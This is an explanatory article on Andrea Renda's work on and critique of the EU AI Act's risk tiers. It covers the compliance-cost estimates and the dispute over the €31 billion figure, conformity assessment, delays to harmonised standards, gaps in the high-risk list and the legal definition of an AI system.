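# Andrea Renda on the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act

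## The AI Act's risk tiers and Renda's part in the debate

Andrea Renda is a scholar of regulation and Director of Research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It bases a firm's obligations on the risk that its AI system poses. Renda advised the European Commission before it proposed the law and led the study that estimated the cost of complying with it. He then published criticism of the text while EU legislators were still negotiating it.

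Renda holds a doctorate in law and economics from Erasmus University Rotterdam. According to CEPS's biography page *Andrea Renda*, he became Director of Research on 1 November 2023 and also leads the think tank's unit on global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy. In September 2023, he already headed that unit as a senior research fellow and sat on an advisory board of the European Parliament's panel on science and technology (CEPS, 2023). Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU politics, introduced him on its podcast as someone who had worked on the Act since its conception and had advised EU policymakers during the negotiations.

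Renda's involvement predates the Act. *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists him as a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with the affiliation "College of Europe Faculty & CEPS". The European Commission had set up the 52-member group to draft ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. According to the Commission, the group's work was central to its approach to AI, and the 2020 White Paper, the first outline of a law, drew on the group's recommendations.

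Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the evidence of harm from AI, compared other countries' policies and estimated compliance costs. They also analysed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers from the public consultation on the White Paper. Two of their findings bear directly on the design of the Act. They found that the risks of AI depend heavily on the context and the specific use, so the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. They also found that no country had yet attempted a comprehensive law on AI across all sectors, although there were proposals for graded schemes, such as the German Data Ethics Commission's five levels of "criticality", with a full or partial ban at the top.

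### The four tiers

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Legislators sorted AI uses into risk tiers in advance, so a firm finds out which rules it must follow by looking up where its system falls rather than by calculating the risk.

The Act's top tier is prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Nobody may rate people on their behaviour or personal traits over time if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. The next tier is high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Firms may sell these only if the systems meet the Act's main requirements. The third tier carries only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission (2026) announced in *Commission starts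 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*. The Act barely regulates the remaining systems, such as spam filters, though other EU law still covers them and firms must take some steps to support their staff's understanding of AI.

The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is a high-risk system, and it must also disclose that it is a chatbot. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks, are subject to duties outside the four tiers.

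Most of the Act's weight falls on the high-risk tier, and a system can enter it by two routes.

One route to high-risk status is through existing product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that reads scans for signs of cancer will often qualify as such a medical device. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. A component that only assists the user, adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Section B of the annex lists laws for other products, including cars and aircraft. Hardly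 any of the Act's duties apply directly to AI in these products, because the EU intends to write equivalent requirements into those laws.

The other route is Annex III, a list of purposes. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Within each area the annex names particular uses, so a system does not become high-risk merely because a school or a court has bought it. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals.

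### What a provider must do

The main duties fall on the provider, the firm or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Suppose that a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The Act does not number the steps, but they depend on one another in roughly this order:

1. The company sets up a quality management system, meaning the documented procedures by which it makes sure that it complies. Small firms may do this on a smaller scale.
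2. It identifies the risks that the software poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It takes measures against them and tests whether the measures work. This process continues for as long as the software is in use.
3. It examines the data used for training and testing. If the training data are past hiring decisions, it has to look for bias in those decisions.
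4. It designs the software to record events automatically, to let a person oversee and override it, and to reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
5. It writes technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for its customers.
6. It carries out the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements.
7. It signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database. Only then may it sell.

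For this company, the sixth step is a self-assessment, as it is for nearly all Annex III systems. Providers of biometric systems must instead use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such assessments, unless they have applied harmonised standards in full. An AI system that enters the tier through Annex I goes through the assessment prescribed by the product law, which also covers the Act's requirements.

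The company still has duties after it sells the software. It must follow a plan for monitoring how the system performs in use, keep its documentation for ten years, and retain the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system turns out not to comply, the company must repair, disable, withdraw or recall it. The company must also report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. A substantial change to the system triggers a new conformity assessment. The employer that uses the software is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

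### The product-safety model

The Act borrows this sequence from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general model for product-safety law since 2008, which also covers goods such as toys and machinery. Under that model the law states only broad requirements, for example that a product must be safe or, in the AI Act, that a system must be suitably accurate. The Commission then asks the European standards organisations to turn each requirement into a detailed technical specification. Once the Commission has published the reference of such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement it covers. Firms may choose another method, but then they have to show that it is good enough. After the conformity assessment the manufacturer applies the CE mark, and the product can move freely across the single market. National authorities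 inspect products on sale and can order them off the market. Because the model leaves much of the law's practical content to the standards, the law is delayed when they are late.

### From White Paper to current law

The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 set out a simpler scheme, with binding rules for high-risk AI and a voluntary label for the rest. The proposal of 21 April 2021 introduced the tiers, and the Commission lists the study led by Renda as support for the impact assessment of the same date.

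The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022 and tried to keep systems with only a minor influence on decisions out of the high-risk tier. Parliament followed in June 2023. It wanted more prohibitions, a requirement that deployers assess effects on fundamental rights, and rules for the large models that ChatGPT had made famous. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations to take effect in stages.

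The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems and added to its list of prohibited practices.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
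| High-risk duties, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new prohibition covers apps built to "undress" people in photographs. A provider also breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to produce such images.

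Machinery moved from the main part of Annex I to Section B. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027 it must also specify where other product laws already protect people as well as the Act does, so that firms need not meet the same requirement twice. Systems already on sale when the high-risk duties start will be largely exempt from them. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model by then, it may keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

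Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* that it extended timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". The amendment does keep all four tiers. But no provider has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so disagreements over their cost and usefulness still rest on estimates and argument.

### Whose views the texts express

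Renda wrote few of the relevant texts alone. The 2021 study has thirteen authors, from CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission's digital department paid for it under a framework contract identified on CEPS's project page, *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. According to a notice at the front, the study reflects only its authors' views. But the Commission set the task, and authors are less likely to object to a law in a study written to support its impact assessment. The guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence are even weaker evidence of Renda's views, because the group issued its draft without prejudice to the positions of individual members.

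Two other joint papers, both from 2022, are more openly critical. *The AI Act and emerging EU digital acquis* looks for overlaps and gaps between the Act and other EU digital laws. The catalogue European Sources Online, under *Renda, Andrea*, credits it to Artur Bogucki, Alex Engler, Clément Perarnaud and Renda. The other paper, by Engler and Renda, is about the AI value chain, the sequence of organisations that develop an AI system, adapt it and put it to use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, helped to fund both. The institute was lobbying at the time for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, so it was not a neutral funder. This matters most where the papers discuss general-purpose AI, but it is no reason to dismiss them, since readers can check their arguments.

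Renda supports a law whose duties depend on the level of risk. His criticism, most of it shared with co-authors, concerns how the AI Act defines risk, assigns systems to tiers and checks that providers comply.

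## What high-risk obligations would cost, and who should check compliance

Many of the figures cited for the cost of the AI Act's high-risk obligations come from the 2021 study that Renda led. Defenders and critics of the Act have used the study's tables to reach totals that differ by a factor of more than ten. The study also estimated the price of having an outside body examine an AI system, which is relevant to the disagreement over whether the law should let providers check their own compliance.

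### How the study arrived at 17%

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, which estimates what a rule costs the firms that must follow it. The analyst breaks each requirement into tasks, such as checking data or holding a meeting, looks up how long each task takes, and multiplies the time by an hourly wage. The times came from the German government's standard tables, which list times for each type of task at several levels of complexity. The wage was €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. The estimate also included the cost of purchases and extra staff.

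The team applied these costs to a notional "AI unit", a piece of AI that costs €170,000 to develop. A system that costs twice as much counts as two units. For example, the tasks needed to meet the robustness and accuracy requirement take 4,750 minutes (about 79 hours) and cost €2,533. Outside security testing adds €5,000, and a twentieth of a data scientist's working year adds €3,200, bringing the total to €10,733.

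| Requirement | Cost per AI unit |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of €170,000, which is the source of the "17%" later cited in public debate. Only about €11,000 of the total is labour priced from the German tables. The other €18,300 is mostly extra staff and security testing, so the result depends heavily on what the team thought a firm would have to buy or hire.

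Firms already do some of this work because customers expect a product to function or because data protection law requires it. Renda and colleagues estimated that this "business as usual" would reduce the cost by 36% by 2025, to €18,629 per unit, or 11% of the development cost. The estimate rests on assumptions rather than measurements of the saving. They assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, could avoid half the cost, ranked the other sectors by how intensively they use data, and assumed that most would narrow the gap by 2025. If the gap did not narrow, the saving would be only about 9%.

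Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the five requirements in the 2020 White Paper, not those in the final Act, which also requires a continuing risk management process and monitoring after sale. They called the exercise tentative. They left out the cost of reaching the market late and of external legal advice, for which they found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. They mainly estimated compliance costs after firms had adjusted, not in the first years. Industry experts also told them that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. All this suggests that early costs would be higher than the table shows.

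### The dispute over €31 billion

The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor, a technology news site, describes as pro-industry. In July 2021 the center's analyst Benjamin Mueller published a much-quoted estimate, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021), which put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. The €31 billion figure can be reproduced from numbers in the 2021 study. Its higher forecast for EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025 is about €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion.

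Moritz Laurer, Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had all worked on the study, replied that September in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They objected that Mueller had applied compliance costs to every AI system, although the main duties apply only to high-risk ones, and that he had ignored the work firms do anyway. Their study had assumed 10% of systems would be high-risk. On €100 of AI spending, compliance costs €17 if the law covers every system and €1.70 if it covers a tenth of them. After the 36% reduction, about €1.10 remains. Adding up the study's yearly estimates in the same way reduces the five-year total from €31.3 billion to about €2.4 billion.

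Mueller had also attributed the numbers to the Commission's own impact assessment. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson likewise criticised him for confusing the study with the assessment. The confusion matters because the Commission had left some of the study's cost categories out of its assessment. According to an article excerpted by ITIF (2021), Commission staff omitted the cost of a quality management system, reasoning that most AI companies already had one.

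Mueller defended his total to Tech Monitor by arguing that up to 35% of the European economy is in sectors that the Act treats as high-risk. But as CEPS pointed out in its reply, the high-risk duties apply only to particular uses within those sectors. Even a 35% share would give only about €11 billion over five years, before any reduction for existing work.

He had a better answer on business as usual. If companies already do what the Act demands, he said, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will. Both points have some merit. The law adds neither cost nor protection when it requires work that firms would do anyway, so the case for it has to rest on the remaining 64%.

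The reply conceded that other researchers could challenge the 10% assumption and noted that the Commission expected a share of 5 to 15%. A year later, *The AI Act and Emerging EU Digital Acquis* (Bogucki, Engler and colleagues, 2022), which Renda co-wrote, gave the Commission's estimate as 5 to 10% and observed that the list of high-risk uses kept growing. None of these figures comes from a count of actual systems. Mueller also said, in the article excerpted by ITIF, that the debate depended on this share. The table applies the study's rates to several possible values.

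| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Cost per €100 of all AI spending | After the 36% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.86 | €0.55 |
| 10% | €1.72 | €1.10 |
| 15% | €2.58 | €1.64 |
| 35% | €6.03 | €3.84 |
| 100% | €17.22 | €10.96 |

These are averages over all AI spending. A firm that makes nothing but high-risk systems faces the bottom row whatever the share is.

### The small firm's €400,000

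In the Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also claimed that a business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. Laurer, Renda and Yeung suspected that he had added their figures of up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. They objected that a firm bears the full cost only if it has no such system, and that later products cost less.

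Their reply is weaker on this point. The sum comes from Renda and colleagues' own study, where it is the top of a range from €264,400 to €401,450 for the first year of a firm with 100 employees and no existing system. Mueller's mistake was to apply it to a small business, which he defines as having up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a firm with 50 employees, the study gives €216,000 to €319,000, so he overstated the maximum by about a quarter. This error is far smaller than the one in the €31 billion figure.

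A Commission official, by contrast, understated the costs by telling Tech Monitor that companies with a quality management system would have no additional costs. In the study, upgrading an existing system and getting one product assessed costs between €117,750 and €174,800, plus annual maintenance. Not every existing system is sufficient, either. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

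The underlying numbers rest on limited evidence. They come largely from one expert on health software at Philips, Koen Cobbaert, who described the costs of a medical device company. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop considered his estimates the most realistic. Up to €114,000 of the €401,450 is for outside audits and reviews, which a provider that assesses itself would not have to pay for.

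The €31 billion figure reappeared in March 2026 in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association. The article gives no source for the figure and does not repeat it in the text. Mueller's 2021 report is the likely origin, though the article does not cite it, because both warn of a 20% fall in AI investment and a loss of up to 40% of small firms' profits. The article's own estimate of the Act's cost is €3.3 billion a year, which would take more than nine years to add up to €31 billion.

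Bonefeld-Dahl also cites the 2021 study as putting the minimum initial cost for a company of 50 workers at €320,000. In the study, €319,000 is the maximum for a company of that size, and it includes the first year's maintenance.

### The price of an outside examination

None of the per-€100 figures above includes a conformity assessment. Renda and colleagues estimated that having a notified body examine one AI unit would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or 10 to 14% of the unit's development cost. The higher figure consists of €4,800 for 150 hours of paperwork inside the firm and €18,200 for 49 hours of review, testing and audit by the notified body. The lower figure applies when the AI is part of a product that a notified body already examines, so the two procedures share some of the paperwork and testing.

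If a tenth of AI spending is high-risk, such examinations add between €1.00 and €1.35 to every €100 of AI spending. The requirements themselves add €1.10, so the examinations roughly double the total cost. The real cost could be higher. The team compared its estimate with the cost of security certificates for IT products, which is €25,000 to €35,000 in France and €40,000 on average in the Netherlands. Experts at its workshop also expected testing to cost more, because there were no common procedures for testing AI.

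Firms might not have found anyone to do the work, because suitably qualified notified bodies were, according to the study, "in extremely short supply". Under the EU's medical device law, these bodies seldom, if ever, examined individual products that contained software, because they lacked the expertise, exhaustive testing was practically impossible, and they feared liability for defects they missed. They usually audited the manufacturer's quality management system and reviewed its documents instead. Renda and colleagues concluded that examining AI products one by one did not seem feasible at the time, so the price they gave was for a service that was barely available.

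### Self-assessment and enforcement

The Commission's proposal spared most providers this expense by letting them assess themselves. Bogucki and colleagues doubted in 2022 that this would be enough. Because the EU had struggled to enforce data protection law against large technology companies, they inferred that third-party certification before sale would be "a more powerful option". They acknowledged that it could burden many providers and deployers, depending on the share of systems classed as high-risk. At the study's prices, the extra cost per €100 would be at least €0.50 if 5% of systems were classed as high-risk and up to €2 if 15% were.

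Their argument supports some check before sale more clearly than it supports using notified bodies to do it. A notified body works under contract for the provider it assesses, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal scholars have criticised this dependence. The experience with data protection also suggests strengthening public authorities instead.

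Bogucki and colleagues also called for a unified enforcement agency, which they described as "absolutely necessary". The national market surveillance authorities, which would enforce most of the Act, were known to be less active than data protection authorities, and the proposed European AI Board had little power. The new agency would build on the AI Board and existing national resources, pool expertise across the EU's digital laws and spare firms from dealing with several regulators. Bogucki and colleagues also wanted individuals and consumer groups to be able to seek redress.

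Legislators accepted only part of this. The adopted Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions, but it leaves enforcement of the high-risk duties mainly to national authorities, which member states have been slow to set up.

The Act also kept self-assessment as the rule for every area of Annex III except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards in full, so late standards create more work for notified bodies. Jacobs and colleagues question whether the procedures in product law, which cover AI in products such as medical devices, suit risks specific to AI. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which supervises private assessment organisations, but they write in their own name.

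Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, go further and recommend mandatory audits by independent third parties, repeated over a system's life. They argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight in areas such as employment and law enforcement. Two of the nine co-authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain from mandatory audits. No provider has yet had to carry out a self-assessment under the Act, so they argue from principle, and it is still unknown whether providers would pass systems that an outsider would reject.

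### Standards in practice

Renda does not appear to have published his own view on harmonised standards. The 2021 study, which he led, noted that AI had no widely accepted standards and that experts expected developing them to take several years. CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) covered the subject in more detail, but it names no author, so it cannot be attributed to him. It warned that industry dominated the drafting, that the responsible committee did not disclose its members, and that the two-year deadline might be unrealistic.

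The deadline was indeed unrealistic. The two main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, and the Commission formally requested standards in May 2023. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that by April 2025 the work was behind schedule and likely to run into 2026. That October the organisations adopted exceptional measures, announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to the law firm CMS, the measures removed some stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

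A timetable presented by Hallensleben (2025) scheduled most public consultations for November 2025 to February 2026 and most of the work on the comments for the second quarter of 2026. After a standard is published, the European Commission must still review it before citing it in the Official Journal.

Standards may also change the cost estimates. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 European AI providers about the draft standards. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of their study, reports that about 35 standards were planned, that a firm needs six to 12 months to implement one, and that compliance would cost small and medium-sized firms from about €200,000 a year. That is nearly three times the €71,400 that Renda and colleagues allowed for yearly maintenance. But the two figures do not cover the same work, and the firms interviewed stood to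 gain from lighter rules.

The delay weakens self-assessment in particular. Without a standard for accuracy, for example, a company that makes software for ranking job applicants has to decide how accurate it should be and then judge whether its own product meets that level.

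## Whether the tiers capture the right risks

The cost of compliance and the choice of assessor matter mainly for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Renda examined that classification in September 2022 with Bogucki and two other co-authors. They compared the Commission's proposal, and the amendments then under discussion, with 14 other pieces of EU legislation. They also interviewed experts and held a workshop, and they listed 35 overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies, 14 of them with data protection law.

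They began by defending the proposal as "far from over-regulatory", because most of its duties fell on a group of systems that the Commission put at 5 to 10% of the market. They even doubted that it was a "horizontal" law, one that applies across all sectors, compared with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But a law that covers few systems will probably miss some harmful ones, and closing each gap widens the law and so weakens this defence. Most of their criticisms concern such gaps.

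### When manipulation becomes illegal

The 2021 proposal banned AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques, which they do not consciously notice, if physical or psychological harm was likely. Bogucki and colleagues agreed with the idea but could not tell how much manipulation it took to break the law. One of their examples was dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices, for instance by making a cancel button hard to find. Data protection, platform and consumer law already restricted some of these designs, and the proposal added a fourth set of rules.

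Legislators rewrote the ban. Article 5, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now has four elements:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, to an appreciable degree.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
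4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, so a financial loss can count. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines do not require human intent to deceive, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the ban covers dark patterns when they are likely to cause significant harm, and that it requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour. But the Commission recommended judging each case in its context, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. Firms that risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover now have better criteria, but "significant" still has no fixed meaning.

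### A list that kept growing

The high-risk list was also unsettled. In 2022, a draft report by two parliamentary committees proposed adding AI used in insurance and medical triage, and AI that interacts with children or affects democratic processes. Each addition made the Commission's estimate less credible, and Bogucki and colleagues had based their own defence on that estimate.

Legislators accepted much of this. The adopted Annex III includes insurance pricing (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026), emergency triage and systems meant to influence elections. It has no category for AI that interacts with children, but providers of high-risk systems must consider whether their system is likely to harm people under 18. To offset the longer list, legislators added the exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

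Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation, but only within an area already in Annex III, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. It may remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission must also review the list every year. Covering a dangerous use in an area that nobody foresaw would still require an amendment to the Act.

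The high-risk tier can also grow through interpretation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the system screening job applicants. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission consulted on the draft until July 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, promised a final version by the end of the year.

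### Harm to society and the environment

The proposal covered risks to safety and to fundamental rights. Bogucki and colleagues wanted legislators to consider wider effects on society, the environment and public knowledge too. Their example was manipulation that affects whole segments of society. The GDPR protects individuals against profiling, so it does little about a campaign that shifts the behaviour of a large group while barely harming any one member.

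The adopted Act's aims are broader than its tests for risk. Article 1 now mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The ban on manipulation covers harm to groups, and providers must report serious environmental damage as an incident. But the Commission can add a use to Annex III only because of a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so it could not add a use that harmed only a river's wildlife. A provider's own risk analysis covers the same three risks. The Act treats society-wide harm as a separate test only for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which have their own rules.

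### Several systems, one harm

Bogucki and colleagues thought that perhaps the most significant gap was the assumption of "one AI system – one risk – one user". Several low-risk systems can cause serious harm when they interact. For example, an employer might combine a program that extracts facts from CVs, another that corrects their formatting and a third that matches keywords. Each does a minor task, but together they may decide who gets an interview. Bogucki and colleagues thought that forthcoming liability rules might cover such cases. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability later that month but withdrew it in 2025.

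The 2026 draft guidelines do address the employer's case. Enzai, which sells compliance software, quotes them as stating that "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system" for classification. A component that would qualify for an exception alone loses it if the combined system influences key aspects of a high-risk decision. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions if they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose.

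That condition leaves out systems that nobody meant to combine. If competing landlords' pricing programs react to one another and drive up rents, there may be no shared purpose to classify. Article 3 helps a little because it defines foreseeable misuse to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, but providers must assess such misuse only if their system is already high-risk. The high-risk rules therefore still don't cover accidental interaction between low-risk systems, the hardest case that Bogucki and colleagues raised.

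### Uses left to other laws

The Commission deliberately left most AI on large platforms, such as search, content moderation and recommendations, to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Bogucki and colleagues understood the wish to avoid duplicate rules but feared a gap. Very large platforms must assess their systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, but nothing tied those assessments to the AI Act's conformity assessment. They also found that the two laws overlap for a system that recommends job advertisements on a very large platform, which must offer an option without profiling under the Digital Services Act and meet accuracy requirements under the AI Act.

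Legislators kept this division, and overlaps remain. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, found that very large platforms may have to assess risks under both laws, especially if they offer general-purpose models. The study concluded that each EU digital law is well targeted on its own, but that together the laws are complex and often duplicative.

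The GDPR requires an impact assessment from the organisation that uses personal data in risky ways, while the proposed AI Act made the provider of the AI system responsible for assessing risk. Bogucki and colleagues raised the possibility of a similar assessment by the deployer, and legislators introduced one for certain deployers. Graux and colleagues now list it among the overlaps with the GDPR, because it often covers the same cases as the GDPR assessment under different procedures.

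Other fixes to the Act worked better. It now uses "deployer" instead of "user", which could be confused with the person whose data a system processes. It exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. It requires training data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", which eases a conflict with privacy techniques such as using artificial data. Providers may also process sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk tier.

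### Exclusions

Bogucki and colleagues criticised three exclusions, the first of which concerned transport. The proposal left out AI governed by aviation, vehicle, marine and rail law, and they warned that crowd monitoring at airports might also be excluded. The adopted exclusion applies to systems that are high-risk because of those product laws, so it does not automatically cover every camera in an airport. But one of the laws concerns aviation security, so some airport monitoring may still be excluded.

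National security was a second concern. Member states wanted an exemption for it, but "national security" has no strict legal definition, and a broad reading could remove many systems from the law. Bogucki and colleagues asked legislators to state that the Act covers systems with both civilian and military uses. Article 2 exempts systems only to the extent that organisations use them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This largely meets their request, although the Act does not define national security, and the exemption also applies to private contractors.

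They also objected to exempting systems already in use, such as the software universities bought during the pandemic to watch students taking exams online. Under the proposal, even practices that the Act prohibits could have continued in border control if they began early enough. The adopted Act requires older AI in the EU's large border and security databases to meet the high-risk requirements by the end of 2030, and the prohibitions apply regardless. The exam software is still exempt as an older system if a private firm uses it, and the 2026 postponement gave firms another 16 months to put exempt Annex III systems on the market.

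### Which software counts as AI

The tiers apply only to software that the law regards as AI. The Commission proposed a broad definition with an annex of techniques, from machine learning to hand-written rules and statistics. The Council preferred a narrower definition, limited to systems that "infer" how to complete a task and have "elements of autonomy". In *What's in a name?*, Renda and Engler (2023) defended a broad definition.

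Renda and Engler opposed a narrow definition of AI mainly because simple programs can do similar harm. An applicant rejected without explanation cannot see inside a simple formula any more than inside a neural network, and researchers had found racial and gender bias in computer programs dating back to the 1970s. Renda and Engler also expected firms to game a narrow definition. A developer could choose hand-written rules where machine learning would be more accurate, just to stay outside the law. Or it could train a model on past decisions, translate the result into if-then rules, and present it as ordinary software, which would escape the Act while treating people the same way as before.

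They added that many products mix techniques, so firms would have to work out which parts a narrow law covered. Updating an annex would be an easier way to include new techniques than amending the law.

Renda and Engler answered the charge of over-regulation by arguing that two filters followed the definition of AI, the annex of techniques and the risk tiers. The annex is a weak filter because it included statistical methods in general. Most of the filtering therefore depends on the tiers, which Renda and Engler admitted could be too broad or ambiguous. For this reason, they wanted an AI Office to decide, with sectoral regulators and independent experts, which techniques and applications were high-risk in each context. The same network would adapt the requirements to each use, instead of leaving this to the standards organisations.

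Grady, who works for ITIF, argued for a narrow definition that covers only the approaches that create significant challenges, because a broad one penalises technologies that pose no new risk. The legal scholar Martin Ebers similarly argues that the adopted Act puts safer designs at a disadvantage, because many of its requirements respond to the unpredictability of machine learning but also apply to predictable software in the same field. This objection is compatible with Renda and Engler's proposal to tailor the rules by technique, but it conflicts with their view that the starting definition should be broad.

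Article 3 combines the two approaches. It follows the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as Renda and Engler had suggested, but keeps the Council's verb, "infers". It defines an AI system as one that has some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act no longer includes the annex of techniques.

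Experts disagree about how much software the Act's definition of AI covers. Ebers thinks it covers almost all software, since it sets no minimum level of autonomy and makes adaptation optional. In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) find the word "infers" vague and warn that excluding rule-based systems could let firms escape the law, especially when the rules come from machine learning. They illustrate the problem with COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The Commission has rejected the widest reading, stating in its guidelines that not every automated decision-making system is AI. The loophole that Renda and Engler predicted may therefore exist, and its size depends on how courts interpret "infers".

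The Act did not adopt their plan for the AI Office to decide, sector by sector, which techniques are high-risk. It does tailor some requirements to the technique used. For example, high-risk systems that involve no training need to meet the data requirements only for their test data.

### Risk, benefit and rights

Ebers favours risk-based regulation but denies that the Act is a true example of it. He first argues that legislators considered harm without properly weighing benefits. For example, an opaque neural network may diagnose a disease more accurately than a system whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. Article 7 includes benefits, but only as one of many factors the Commission considers when it changes the high-risk list.

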